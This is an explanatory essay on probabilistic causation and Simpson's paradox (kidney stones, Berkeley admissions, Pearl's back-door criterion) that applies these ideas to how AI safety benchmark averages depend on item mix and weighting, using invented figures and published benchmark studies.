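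Twardy and Korb distinguish objective homogeneity from epistemic homogeneity, which requires only that we know of no further property that matters. Researchers have to work with the epistemic kind. Twardy and Korb regard the objective kind as the goal, and each improvement in our knowledge of causes as a step towards it. Dupré has dismissed this sort of goal as a "metaphysical fig leaf".

Twardy and Korb's treatment of smoking is less convincing. They accept the general claim "smoking causes cancer" because smoking has the required impact in at least one context. But if the protective gene existed, smoking would also prevent cancer in at least one context, so the opposite claim would be just as acceptable. They suggest that the conventions of conversation could exclude the exceptions, but leave the details to people who take ordinary language philosophy seriously.

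Dupré and Cartwright (1988) raise another objection to objective homogeneity, arguing that a cause can have opposite effects even within a uniform group. Their example is the contraceptive pill, which can cause thrombosis but also helps prevent it by preventing pregnancy. If we hold pregnancy fixed, we overlook the women saved in this way, and the pill appears only to do harm.

Twardy and Korb reply that we should instead separate the women who would have become pregnant without the pill from those who would not. By their figures, pregnancy multiplies the risk of thrombosis by twelve and a second-generation pill multiplies it by three. Assuming the pill never fails, it cuts the risk from twelve times the normal level to three times in the first group and triples the risk in the second.

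They concede that this answer has a limit. Imagine that nothing beforehand distinguishes the women who would become pregnant, so that every woman has the same chance of it. On the figures above, if that chance is 2 in 11, the average risk without the pill is

(2/11) × 12 + (9/11) × 1 = 3

Taking the pill would likewise make no difference to the probability of thrombosis in this perfectly uniform group, even though it affects thrombosis in two ways. Twardy and Korb therefore add a diagram of causal routes to their account. Roughly, C causes E if deliberately changing C would change the probability of E once we had blocked all but one of the routes between them.

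Glennan rejects unanimity in the debate over units of selection and proposes an approach to causation based on causal mechanisms, the interacting parts through which a cause produces its effect. This approach is attractive because it can explain how the pill both promotes and prevents thrombosis, through two mechanisms, whereas calling its effect "mixed" only states that it does both. But to know whether the pill would raise or lower her own risk, a woman also needs to know how strong each mechanism is and how likely she is to become pregnant.

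### Arrows without plus or minus signs

Weinberger thinks the whole debate put too much weight on whether causes raise probabilities. Many researchers now describe causes with graphical models, in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. The arrow doesn't show whether the effect is positive or negative. Researchers use the diagram to decide which comparisons would measure the effect without distortion, then find its size and direction from the data. They don't first have to decide in how many contexts a cause must raise the probability of its effect.

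Weinberger argues that the earlier theorists confused two problems. The first is confounding, where another factor distorts a comparison, as air pressure does with the barometer and the storm. The second is that a real effect may differ from one context to another. Weinberger quotes Eells defending the requirement that a cause work in every context as a way to control for spurious correlations. Comparing days with the same air pressure does show that the barometer doesn't cause the storm. But making these comparisons separately is enough to control for air pressure, and also requiring their results to agree doesn't improve that control.

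To adapt Weinberger's example, suppose income is the only thing that affects both how much people exercise and their risk of heart disease. Comparing people with the same income then removes the distortion income causes. Family history doesn't need to be held fixed, even though it changes how much exercise helps. Holding more factors fixed can even create a misleading correlation. If restaurants become popular because of either good food or a good view, popular restaurants with good views will tend to have worse food than other popular restaurants, even though food and view are otherwise unrelated.

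Weinberger also finds Dupré's talk of a fair sample unhelpful because it comes without an account of confounding. This criticism is slightly too harsh, since the formula does remove the distortion if we divide the population by the right factors. But Dupré gives no general method for finding those factors, which a causal diagram provides.

Whether a cause promotes or prevents an effect matters just as much to someone who has to act, even if the definition of a cause leaves it out. A causal diagram of the invented training would have an arrow from training to safe responses, and it would have the same arrow if the training helped in every context. Weinberger notes that some causes have no single direction even within one context. If a little safety training made a model safer and a lot made it less safe, the amount of training would not be a positive, negative or neutral cause.

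### Effects and labels

Twardy and Korb point out that anyone who knows the effect in every uniform context can work out whether unanimity holds, but knowing whether it holds isn't enough to work out the effects. The same is true of Dupré's verdict, provided we also know how common each context is. The table compares the invented training with two invented alternatives, one that does less harm to agents and one that has the same effect everywhere.

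| Invented training | Effects in English chat, other chat and agents | Eells's class among all users | Average on benchmark | Average in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +12, +4, −10 points | Mixed | +8.2 | −2.8 |
| Milder harm to agents | +12, +4, −1 points | Mixed | +9.1 | +2.6 |
| Uniform | +8.2, +8.2, +8.2 points | Positive | +8.2 | +8.2 |

Eells puts the first two trainings in the same class, although one reduces the number of safe responses in deployment and the other increases it. By Dupré's rule, the last two both cause safe responses on the benchmark and in deployment, although one of them makes agents less safe. The second column shows both differences. A developer could publish the effects in that column without deciding which training counts as a cause of safety, and each customer could weight them by its own mix of contexts.

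## When does combining subgroups reverse a result?

Dupré's formula gives each context the same weight with the cause as without it. A raw comparison often gives a context different weights in the two cases, which can reverse the direction of an effect as well as distort its size. An intervention can do better in every subgroup and still do worse overall. This is called a Simpson's reversal, after the statistician Edward Simpson, who wrote about the problem in 1951. Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had noticed similar effects about half a century earlier, and Blyth introduced the name "Simpson's paradox" in 1972.

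### Easy and hard requests

Suppose an AI product handles 2,000 requests, half of them with a safeguard, such as a review of the answer before it is sent. These figures are also invented.

| Requests (invented figures) | Ended safely with the safeguard | Ended safely without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98 of 100 (98%) | 855 of 900 (95%) | +3 points |
| Hard | 720 of 900 (80%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | +10 points |
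| All | 818 of 1,000 (81.8%) | 925 of 1,000 (92.5%) | −10.7 points |

The safeguard wins on easy requests and on hard ones, but loses overall by almost 11 points. It loses because it had the harder job. Nine in ten of the requests it handled were hard, against one in ten of the others, perhaps because staff switched it on whenever a request looked difficult. Each overall rate is a weighted average, and the two averages use different weights:

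with the safeguard: 0.10 × 98 + 0.90 × 80 = 81.8

without it: 0.90 × 95 + 0.10 × 70 = 92.5

Standardisation removes the problem by applying one mix to both sides. The 2,000 requests include 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard ones, so an equal mix is the natural choice:

with the safeguard: 0.50 × 98 + 0.50 × 80 = 89.0

without it: 0.50 × 95 + 0.50 × 70 = 82.5

The safeguard now gains 6.5 points. A different common mix would give a different figure, but always one between +3 and +10.

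The same method explains the 10.7-point drop. If the unprotected product had faced the safeguard's load of 10% easy and 90% hard requests, it would have handled 72.5% of them safely. On that load, the safeguard raises the safe rate by 9.3 points (81.8 minus 72.5). The harder load lowers the rate by 20 points (92.5 minus 72.5), which is more than the safeguard adds.

Blyth's paper also shows that a reversal can be very extreme. For example, a safeguard might raise the safe rate from 99% to 100% on easy requests and from 0% to 1% on hard ones. If the product with the safeguard handles almost only hard requests, and the product without it handles almost only easy ones, their overall safe rates will be close to 1% and 99%, respectively.

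Comparing the subgroup rates shows whether a reversal is possible. An overall rate can't be lower than the lowest subgroup rate or higher than the highest, so if the safeguard's worst subgroup rate is above the best rate without it, the safeguard must also do better overall. In the invented table, the safeguard's worst rate is 80% and the best rate without it is 95%, so a reversal is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) adds that whenever the rates overlap like this, some choice of subgroup sizes will produce a reversal.

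### The same mix on both sides

A reversal of this kind can't happen if both sides face the same mix. Let w be a context's share of cases, the same with the intervention as without it. Then

sum of (w × rate with) − sum of (w × rate without) = sum of w × (rate with − rate without)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the subgroup differences. If they are all positive, so is their average.

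A benchmark that runs the same items with and without an intervention meets this condition exactly, no matter how anyone later groups the items, and random assignment meets it approximately.

The benchmark no longer prevents a reversal if more items drop out in one condition than in the other. A model may refuse an item, run out of time or return an answer that the scoring program can't read, and evaluators may then score only the remaining items. Suppose a benchmark has 500 easy and 500 hard items, and the rates in the invented table apply. On the full set, 89% of answers are safe with the safeguard and 82.5% without it. Now suppose that, without the safeguard, the model runs out of time on 400 of the hard items. The evaluators then count 475 safe answers on the 500 easy items and 70 on the remaining 100 hard ones, or 90.8% overall. This is higher than the 89% with the safeguard, so the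 safeguard appears to do harm.

In this example, the result reverses only if about 340 or more of the 500 hard items drop out. Smaller losses still distort it, and losing 200 would shrink the gain from 6.5 points to 3.4. Evaluators can restore the balance by removing from both sides any item that either side fails to complete, although the result then covers only the items both sides completed. They should at least publish the number of missing items on each side.

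The proof also depends on measuring effects as differences in percentage points. Epidemiologists often use the odds ratio instead, which is the odds of a safe response with the intervention divided by the odds without it. The odds are the number of safe responses divided by the number of unsafe ones. Suppose an intervention raises the safe rate from 20% to 50% in one group and from 50% to 80% in another of the same size. The odds ratio is 4 in both groups. Combined, the rate rises from 35% to 65%, the same 30-point gain as in each group, but the odds ratio is about 3.4. An equal mix prevents the odds ratio from reversing direction, but the combined figure can still lie outside the range of the subgroup figures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a case in which pooling halves an odds ratio that was the same in every subgroup.

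Incident logs don't prevent this kind of reversal, because nobody arranged for the product to face the same requests with and without the safeguard. A log of the invented product would list 182 unsafe outcomes with the safeguard and 75 without it, out of a thousand requests each. Anyone who read only the log would want to switch the safeguard off. User votes have the same weakness if people choose which version to use and when to vote. If people save one version for their most difficult questions, it will get complaints because the questions are difficult.

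The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports simulations in which reversals appeared in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. That low rate is not very reassuring for logs, because people don't apply safeguards at random, and using them mostly on the hardest cases can produce a reversal.

### A harder load for the better operation

*Confounding and Simpson's paradox* (Julious and Mullee, 1994) describes a real reversal in data on kidney stone treatments. Charig and colleagues, who published the data in 1986, compared open surgery with percutaneous nephrolithotomy, in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small puncture in the skin.

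| Kidney stones | Successful open operations | Successful puncture operations |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery had a higher success rate than the puncture operation for both small and large stones, but a lower one overall. Three-quarters of the open operations were for large stones, compared with less than a quarter of the puncture operations, and large stones were harder to treat by either method. *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* compares the influence of stone size with that of treatment. Operations succeeded for 88% of small stones and 72% of large ones, a difference of 16 percentage points, while the overall difference between the treatments was 5 points.

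Of the 700 patients, 49% had large stones and 51% had small ones. Applying that mix to both treatments gives success rates of 83.3% for open surgery and 77.9% for the puncture operation, so open surgery's 5-point deficit becomes an advantage of just over 5 points. *Causal Confirmation Measures* makes the same adjustment and also favours open surgery. The adjustment accounts only for stone size, so the corrected figures could still be misleading if surgeons also chose between the operations according to patients' age or general health.

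### Three problems that share a name

It's easy to call any misleading average a Simpson's paradox, but three different problems tend to get the name.

| Problem | Effects within subgroups | What goes wrong | Does the same mix on both sides prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson's reversal | All in the same direction | The two sides have different mixes, so the overall comparison points the other way | Yes |
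| Hidden harm | Positive in some, negative in others | A positive average conceals the losses | No |
| Change of sign with the mix | Positive in some, negative in others | The average is positive for one mix and negative for another | No |

The invented safety training from the first section helps chat users and harms agents. Its average effect is positive on the benchmark, which hides the harm to agents, and negative in deployment. A Simpson's reversal was impossible because both sides of each comparison had the same mix of chat users and agents. The invented safeguard, by contrast, harms neither subgroup, and its negative overall figure comes entirely from how staff used it.

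Standardisation removes a Simpson's reversal. However, a standardised average can hide a harmed subgroup just as easily as a raw average can, and it still depends on which common mix of subgroups the analyst chose.

The best-known example, the Berkeley admissions case that Cartwright discussed, isn't strictly a Simpson's reversal, because women didn't have the higher admission rate in every department. In 1973, the graduate school admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, according to Brookings' *When average isn't good enough*. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Of the six departments analysed by Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, four admitted women at a higher rate than men. Men had the higher rate in the other two, by 37% to 34% and by 28% to 24%. Giving each department the same weight for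 men as for women produces overall rates of 39% for men and 43% for women, which reverses the direction of the overall gap.

### Simpson's dirty playing cards

Standardising was clearly right for the kidney stones, but it isn't always, and you can't tell from the numbers alone when it is. Simpson (1951) demonstrated this in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables* by giving one set of figures two meanings.

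In the first version, an investigator wants to know whether colour is related to being a court card (a king, queen or knave) in a pack of 52. A baby has dirtied some of the cards, so the investigator also records which ones are dirty, in case it matters. In the second version, the same 52 entries represent patients. Plain cards are treated patients and court cards are untreated ones. Red means alive and black means dead, while dirty cards are males and clean cards are females.

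| Group | Red among plain cards, or survivors among the treated | Red among court cards, or survivors among the untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty cards, or males | 8 of 13 (62%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Clean cards, or females | 12 of 27 (44%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

In each separate group, plain cards are more likely to be red, and treated patients are more likely to survive. Both differences vanish when the groups are combined. (Simpson's own example is therefore one in which a difference disappears, not one in which it reverses.)

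Simpson thought the combined row obviously gave the sensible answer for the cards, because a card's colour has nothing to do with whether it is a court card. He thought the separate rows gave the sensible answer for the patients, because a treatment that helps both males and females can hardly be worthless to people overall.

Every number is the same in both versions, so an analyst can't decide from the numbers alone whether to combine the groups or divide them. The versions differ in how the groups came about. In the card version, the baby preferred red cards to black ones and court cards to plain ones, so a card's colour and type affected whether it got dirty, whereas in the medical version treatment doesn't affect whether a patient is male. Simpson relied on this difference but never described it in causal terms, and the word "causal" doesn't appear in his paper.

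### Which groups to compare

In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, the computer scientist Pearl (2013) bases the missing rule on a causal diagram, in which several paths of arrows may connect the intervention to the outcome. Paths that follow the arrows forward from the intervention carry its effect. A path that begins with an arrow pointing into the intervention is a "back-door path", and any association it carries is spurious. For kidney stones, the back-door path runs from the operation back to stone size and then forward to success, because stone size influenced both the surgeon's choice of operation and the result.

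An analyst may divide the data by a factor, according to Pearl's back-door criterion, if two conditions hold:

1. The intervention does not affect the factor.
2. Dividing by the factor blocks every back-door path.

The effect of the intervention can then be calculated from

P(E | do(C)) = sum over contexts of P(E | C and B) × P(B)

Here do(C) means that somebody brings C about, rather than finding it already present. The right-hand side is the same as the left-hand side of Dupré's inequality. Pearl adds a test of whether the analyst has chosen suitable contexts.

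Stone size passes the test, so the kidney-stone data should be divided by stone size. The invented safeguard data should also be divided by difficulty if staff switched the safeguard on for requests that already looked hard. In that case, difficulty was a common cause of the safeguard's use and of the unsafe outcomes, and the right answer is a gain of 6.5 points.

But the same invented table could have come about differently. Suppose the developer assigned users to the two versions at random, and those with the safeguard learned to trust the product and began giving it harder work, so hard requests rose from 10% to 90% of their total. Difficulty then fails the first condition because the safeguard changed it. Random assignment also means there is no back-door path. The combined row therefore gives the correct effect, which is that the safeguard lowers the rate of safe outcomes by 10.7 points.

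A developer might still want to keep the safeguard. With it, users got 720 hard requests handled safely instead of 70, and they might otherwise have taken the hard work to a less reliable product. But they also had 182 unsafe outcomes instead of 75. An analyst who standardised the figures would report a gain and miss this increase.

Both parts of the earlier split of the 10.7 points are now effects of the safeguard. It makes the product 9.3 points safer on the load the product ends up with, and 20 points less safe by attracting that load (assuming that the hard requests are equally hard on both sides). The combined figure is the one to use in deciding whether to switch the safeguard on, but an engineer who wants to know whether the review step catches mistakes will care more about the 9.3.

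The Berkeley case involves the same choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an applicant's sex may influence which department they apply to. If so, sex affects admission partly through department, and anyone interested in the total effect of sex shouldn't divide by department. People reasonably do so anyway because they want to know whether the departments treated men and women differently. That question is only about the part of the effect that doesn't pass through the choice of department.

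If an intervention changes which subgroup a case belongs to, subgroup averages can also change when no individual outcome does. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) gives a medical example called stage migration. Better tests find mild illness in people whom doctors would previously have called healthy. Average survival rises in both groups because these people were the least healthy of the healthy group and are now among the least ill of the ill group, even though nobody receives better treatment or lives longer. A safeguard that relabelled borderline requests from "easy" to "hard" could raise the safe rate in both categories in the same way. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing each request's category before applying the safeguard.

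Splitting the data by a factor can mislead even when the intervention can't affect that factor. For example, a safeguard can't affect past complaints. But suppose that cautious customers, who are more likely to switch it on, and customers with risky work are both more likely to have complained. Among customers who complained, the cautious ones would then be less likely than the others to have risky work, so the safeguard would look better than it is.

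Pearl also warns that dividing the data again can reverse the result again. Students who smoke might get higher grades overall than those who don't, but lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again once the analyst also divides them by their parents' income. Dividing the data further doesn't necessarily make the answer more accurate. The analyst needs to know what causes what, and that knowledge has to come from outside the table. If the diagram is wrong, or an important common cause is missing from the data, applying the criterion won't fix the result.

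### The sure-thing principle

The belief that something good for every group must be good overall resembles the sure-thing principle in decision theory. Under this principle, a person should prefer one act to another if they would prefer it knowing that some event had happened and would also prefer it knowing that the event had not happened. The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the principle in 1954 with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election matters to his decision. He finds that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result.

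Blyth used Simpson's reversal to argue that Savage's principle has limits. His example is a betting game, which the invented safeguard figures can illustrate. The player chooses whether to draw requests at random until one comes up that had the safeguard or until one comes up that did not, then bets that the request ended safely. A player who knew the request was easy would prefer to bet on one with the safeguard, at 98% to 95%. A player who knew it was hard would also prefer the safeguard, at 80% to 70%. By Savage's principle, a player who doesn't know whether the request is easy or hard should also bet on the safeguard. But that bet wins 81.8% of the time, and the other wins 92.5%.

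The principle fails here because the choice of bet changes the chance of drawing a hard request, from 10% to 90%. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made the same point without numbers by changing the election in Savage's example to a mayoral one. Suppose that buying the property would help the Democrat to win, and the businessman thinks this candidate would be a disaster for the city. He would happily buy after the election, whoever had won, but might sensibly refuse to buy before it.

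Jeffrey's solution was to apply the principle only where the event is statistically independent of the act. Pearl considers this too restrictive. In the kidney-stone data, stone size and treatment are strongly associated, so Jeffrey's condition would rule out using the principle. But the choice of treatment doesn't change the size of the stone. Pearl therefore requires only that the act not *cause* a change in the probability of the event. In his version for populations, an action that raises the probability of an outcome in every subgroup must raise it in the whole population, provided the action doesn't change the subgroups' relative sizes.

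With this condition, the principle follows from the same-mix proof, because the weights are the same whether or not anyone takes the action. Pearl's principle also gives sensible medical advice. If stone size is the only factor distorting the comparison, a patient should choose open surgery even before the stone is measured. A patient who relied on the raw totals until then would choose the puncture operation, then switch to open surgery whatever size the stone turned out to be.

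Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether Blyth refuted Savage. Blyth recalled in a conversation with Pearl that Savage came to deny that the game was a counterexample, and Gary Malinas calls the alleged counterexamples "spurious" in his paper *Simpson's Paradox*. Pearl insists that the game violates the principle as Savage worded it, and he seems right about the wording, since Savage's general statement places no limit on what an act may influence. But Savage's example was a presidential election, which one man's purchase of a property could hardly affect, so he may have taken the missing condition for granted.

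People also disagree about why reversals are surprising. Pearl thinks it is because people read the figures causally, and correctly believe that no drug could be bad for men, bad for women and good for people in general. Critics answer that a reversal is just as surprising with red and blue marbles in two bags, where no causation is involved. In a survey of university students described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only 12% realised that the proportions in separate groups don't by themselves determine the proportion in the combined group. Dong, Cai and Zhao also find it somewhat ad hoc to insist that the paradox must be causal. The marble example suggests that plain mistakes about proportions are part of the explanation. This doesn't weaken Pearl's criterion for choosing the right comparison, which doesn't depend on why people are surprised.

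Pearl's condition also limits what a developer can promise about an intervention that helps in every context. Cartwright's theory already meets this condition because her background contexts exclude anything the cause brings about. On her account, the difficulty of a request isn't a background context if the safeguard changes what users ask. Benchmark categories, however, may not exclude effects of the safeguard. The invented safeguard would improve results on both the easy and hard items in a benchmark, but could still lower the rate of safe outcomes after release by encouraging people to ask for riskier things. A benchmark with a fixed list of requests can't detect this, so the developer would have to give the safeguard to randomly chosen users and compare everything the two groups went on to do.

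## How does the mix of test items decide a benchmark's verdict?

Running the same requests with and without an intervention prevents a Simpson's reversal, but the choice of requests still sets the weights in the average. The invented safety training scored +8.2 points with one set of weights and −2.8 with another.

### From items to a score

A safety benchmark is a set of items, often a single request each. Each response scores 1 if it meets the benchmark's criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Evaluators then average the scores, sometimes within each category first, and may also average across several benchmarks.

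Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use pass-or-fail rates as their main or only measure. Such rates count bomb-making instructions the same as an insult. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

Averaging test results always gives each type of test a weight, even if nobody mentions it. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks for *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study by independent researchers and the UK AI Security Institute. The table shows how much each type of test would count under three averaging rules.

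| Type of test | Benchmarks | Items | Weight if items count equally | Weight if benchmarks count equally | Weight if types count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 5 | 2,732 | 54% | 62.5% | 25% |
| Answering harmless requests that look harmful | 1 | 1,318 | 26% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Truthfulness | 1 | 817 | 16% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Contextual harm, in health questions | 1 | 200 | 4% | 12.5% | 25% |

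In an invented example, a developer trains a model to refuse more readily. Its pass rate rises by 10 points on each of the five refusal benchmarks, falls by 25 points on the harmless requests, and doesn't change on anything else. From the same responses, the developer could report a gain of 3.1 points by averaging the eight benchmarks, a loss of 1.1 by pooling the items, or a loss of 3.8 by averaging the four types.

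### Items, categories and the worst case

The same choice arises inside one benchmark. The next table applies three common rules to the invented benchmark, which is 70% English chat, 20% chat in other languages and 10% agent tasks.

| Rule (invented figures) | Safe responses without training | Safe responses with training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over items | 77.5% | 85.7% | +8.2 points |
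| Average over categories | 75% | 77% | +2 points |
| Worst category only | 70% | 65% | −5 points |

Averaging over categories keeps a large category from outweighing a small one, but the result then depends on how evaluators divide the categories. If they split agents into coding, browsing and email, and the training did equal harm in all three, agents would make up three of the five categories and the average would be −2.8 points. If they split English chat into three instead, the average would be +6 points.

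Reporting the worst category avoids choosing weights and suits anyone who can't tolerate a serious failure anywhere, but it is a poor measure of an intervention's effect. The −5 in the table is the difference between chat in other languages, the worst category before training, and agents, the worst category afterwards. The safe rate for agents fell by 10 points. The worst-category score can also miss a loss completely. If training had cut the safe rate in English chat from 80% to 71% and changed nothing else, the worst category would still have been at 70%.

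Small categories cause a further problem, because the lowest of several noisy results is usually too low. If a model's true safe rate is 80% in each of ten categories with 50 items each, the lowest result will typically be around 71%. The same model would look worse on a benchmark with more categories.

### Item counts and real use

An intervention's average effect across test items would predict its average effect in deployment if the benchmark were a fair sample in Dupré's sense, with each context as common in the test as in use. Benchmark builders seldom aim for this. The number of items they include for each context depends on which datasets already existed, how many requests they could write, and which requests earlier models handled poorly.

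A benchmark's name is an unreliable guide to its contents. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes BenchHub, a collection of 54 existing benchmarks in which a classifier has labelled every item by subject and skill. Of the English items, 65.1% fall outside their benchmarks' advertised subjects. The English version of MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, emphasises the humanities and social sciences, while 76.1% of the questions in its Korean counterpart are on science and technology. A model could therefore score lower on the Korean test because of the extra science questions rather than because its Korean is weaker.

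BenchHub mostly concerns capability, but safety benchmarks have gaps too. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the benchmarks they reviewed used isolated, single-turn interactions, and 81% tested only for predefined risks. A context with no test items has zero weight in the average, however common it is in use, so an average over single requests does not measure harm that develops over a long conversation.

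Some benchmark builders choose unusual items on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, reports results on difficult conversations drawn from real use. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". This is a sensible way to measure progress, since an item that every model passes can't separate a better model from a worse one, but it makes the mix of test items less like the mix in real use.

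Evaluators can correct the weights afterwards if they know how common each kind of request is. Yu and colleagues propose the following calculation:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, with request shares from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, so its failure rate was about twice as high for the second kind. But requests of the second kind were also nearly three times as common. The estimated frequency of failures was about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate or toxicity. (The paper's figures for violence and sexual content multiply out only if the two request shares are swapped.)

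The corrected figures still depend on the assumption that the test requests are about as hard to handle as real ones in the same category, which is doubtful if the builders looked for hard cases. They also don't account for severity, so a rarer failure could still do more damage. The data needed for the correction may not exist either. For a demonstration benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues took the frequency of each problem from a US health survey. Such a survey can estimate how many teenagers have a problem, but not how often they raise it with a chatbot.

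### Where the sign changes

The mix in deployment can also change after the test. If the two chat contexts stay equally common, the average effect of the invented training is +0.8 points when agents make up 40% of use and −1.0 when they make up 50%. It turns negative above about 44%, the limit that followed from Dupré's rule. If enough customers moved from chat to agents, the training would become harmful on average even though the model hadn't changed, and rerunning the benchmark would still give +8.2.

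The crossing point depends heavily on the loss among agents, which the benchmark measures least precisely because only 100 of a thousand items would be for agents. If the true loss were 5 points instead of 10, the average would turn negative when agents reached 62% of use. If the loss were 15 points, that would happen at 35%.

Adding agent items would let the evaluators estimate the effect in that category more precisely without forcing them to give it more weight. They can choose each category's weight separately, so a benchmark with 500 agent items could still count agents as 10% of the total for one customer and 60% for another. Averaging over items needlessly makes a category's weight depend on how many items it has.

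### How far rankings move

The mix of items can change which of two models looks better on a real benchmark. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports tests of 15 openly available models on 32,954 English items. In 31 of the 105 possible pairs (29.5%), the model that did better on science questions did worse on questions about art and sports. These tests compared the capabilities of different models, but the same arithmetic applies when comparing one model before and after safety training.

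Some of the swaps probably involved models so close together that chance could reverse them, and the classifier's subject labels were only about 87% accurate. The researchers got a better idea of the size of the problem from a second experiment, in which they repeatedly built tests of 1,000 items in four ways: at random, with subjects balanced, and with the subject mixes of two existing benchmarks. A model's average accuracy moved by 3.39 points between the four methods in English, and by 4.95 points at most. Shifts of this size can reverse a close comparison but won't put a weak model ahead of a strong one. They can still matter to someone buying an English legal chatbot, because a test built for that use ranked a different model first than a general mix did.

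Models with similar total scores can also have different strengths. Among pairs within 5 points in total accuracy, the median difference in the total was 1.24 points, but the typical difference within a subject was 4.70 points.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure of how well a total represents its parts. They call it HARMONY. It starts by giving each part of a benchmark a closeness score, which is 1 if the model's accuracy there equals its overall accuracy and falls towards 0 as the two move apart:

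closeness = exp(−((accuracy in the part − overall accuracy) / b)²)

Here b is a scale that depends on how spread out the accuracies are. Multiplying each part's closeness by its share of the items, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives a set of numbers p. Then

HARMONY = −(sum of p × log p) / log(number of parts)

The result lies between 0 and 1, and a high value means that performance is spread evenly over the parts. For the invented benchmark, HARMONY is 0.59 without the training and 0.43 with it. The drop correctly indicates that the total, though higher after training, describes the trained model less well than the untrained one. However, HARMONY would reach only 0.73 even if the model had the same safe rate in all three contexts, because 70% of the items come from English chat. A low value can therefore reflect an uneven benchmark, an uneven model, or both.

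Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models, dividing each benchmark into groups of questions that a model treated similarly. They then removed questions that were too much alike. Accuracy changed relatively little on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but it changed substantially on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, where the shift was often statistically significant. Some of this contrast arose because they removed more questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY, but the PubMedQA result still shows that a benchmark's overall score can depend on how many near-duplicate questions its builders left in.

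Apart from one benchmark on truthfulness, these tests cover reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. HARMONY also describes performance levels rather than the effect of an intervention. Training that lowered the invented model's safe rate to 60% in every context would raise its HARMONY score to 0.73. Anyone judging safety training would learn more from the three context-specific effects.

### Eight safety benchmarks, more than one kind of safety

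A safety score has a difficulty that reweighting can't solve, which is that its parts may reward opposite behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied this with item response theory, a method from human testing. It treats each model as a test-taker with a hidden ability θ, and gives each item a difficulty d and a discrimination k:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − d)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. The item's discrimination determines how sharply that chance rises with ability. After estimating every model's ability on every benchmark, the researchers looked for a smaller number of underlying factors that would explain why some scores rise and fall together.

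A single factor explained 47% of the variation between the 134 models with complete results. Three factors explained 77%, and the researchers named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Two of the refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, had a correlation of 0.89, so averaging them counts nearly the same behaviour twice. Both correlated negatively, at around −0.7, with the benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. A developer can therefore raise an unweighted average by making a model refuse more requests of every kind, as long as most of the benchmarks reward refusal.

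This is the most direct evidence here on safety scores, and it shows that the eight benchmarks aren't interchangeable. The names of the factors are less certain, as the researchers acknowledge. The two benchmarks behind "contextual harm" are also the only two scored by string matching, so that factor may partly reflect the scoring method. The correlations compare models from many developers, so they don't show what would happen to the other scores if one developer made one model stricter.

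Item response theory also involves a choice of weights. In this version, an item with twice the discrimination counts twice as much towards the estimate of a model's ability, and discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark. The items that count most are those that best separate the tested models, and they may not be the most common or the most dangerous. The method can also shorten a benchmark. On several benchmarks, about ten items chosen to suit each model were enough to estimate the full score. But a short test that reproduces the full score also reproduces the effect of the benchmark's mix of items, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that reproducing the score doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

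### What developers report

A customer could weight the contexts itself if developers published results for each one. Recent system cards, the documents that developers release with new models, include some of these results.

The GPT-6 Astra card groups its results by type of harm, has separate tests for users under 18, and separates ordinary chat from settings where the model takes actions. It does not group results by language. Its most detailed table covers simulated office work, where the model uses email, browsers and sales software. OpenAI ran these tests with and without a confirmation policy, an added instruction about when to ask the user for approval.

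| Unintended outcome (GPT-6 Astra) | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaks of data | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Disruption of a service | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Three further types stayed at zero. The total fell slightly, mostly because there were fewer unauthorised transactions, while data leaks and disruptions rose slightly. These rises aren't evidence of a mixed cause, because they are small enough to be chance and types of harm are not background contexts. The table does show why a total isn't enough for a company whose agents handle private data but never buy anything. That company still couldn't work out its own average, because the table doesn't show how the test scenarios divide between types of work.

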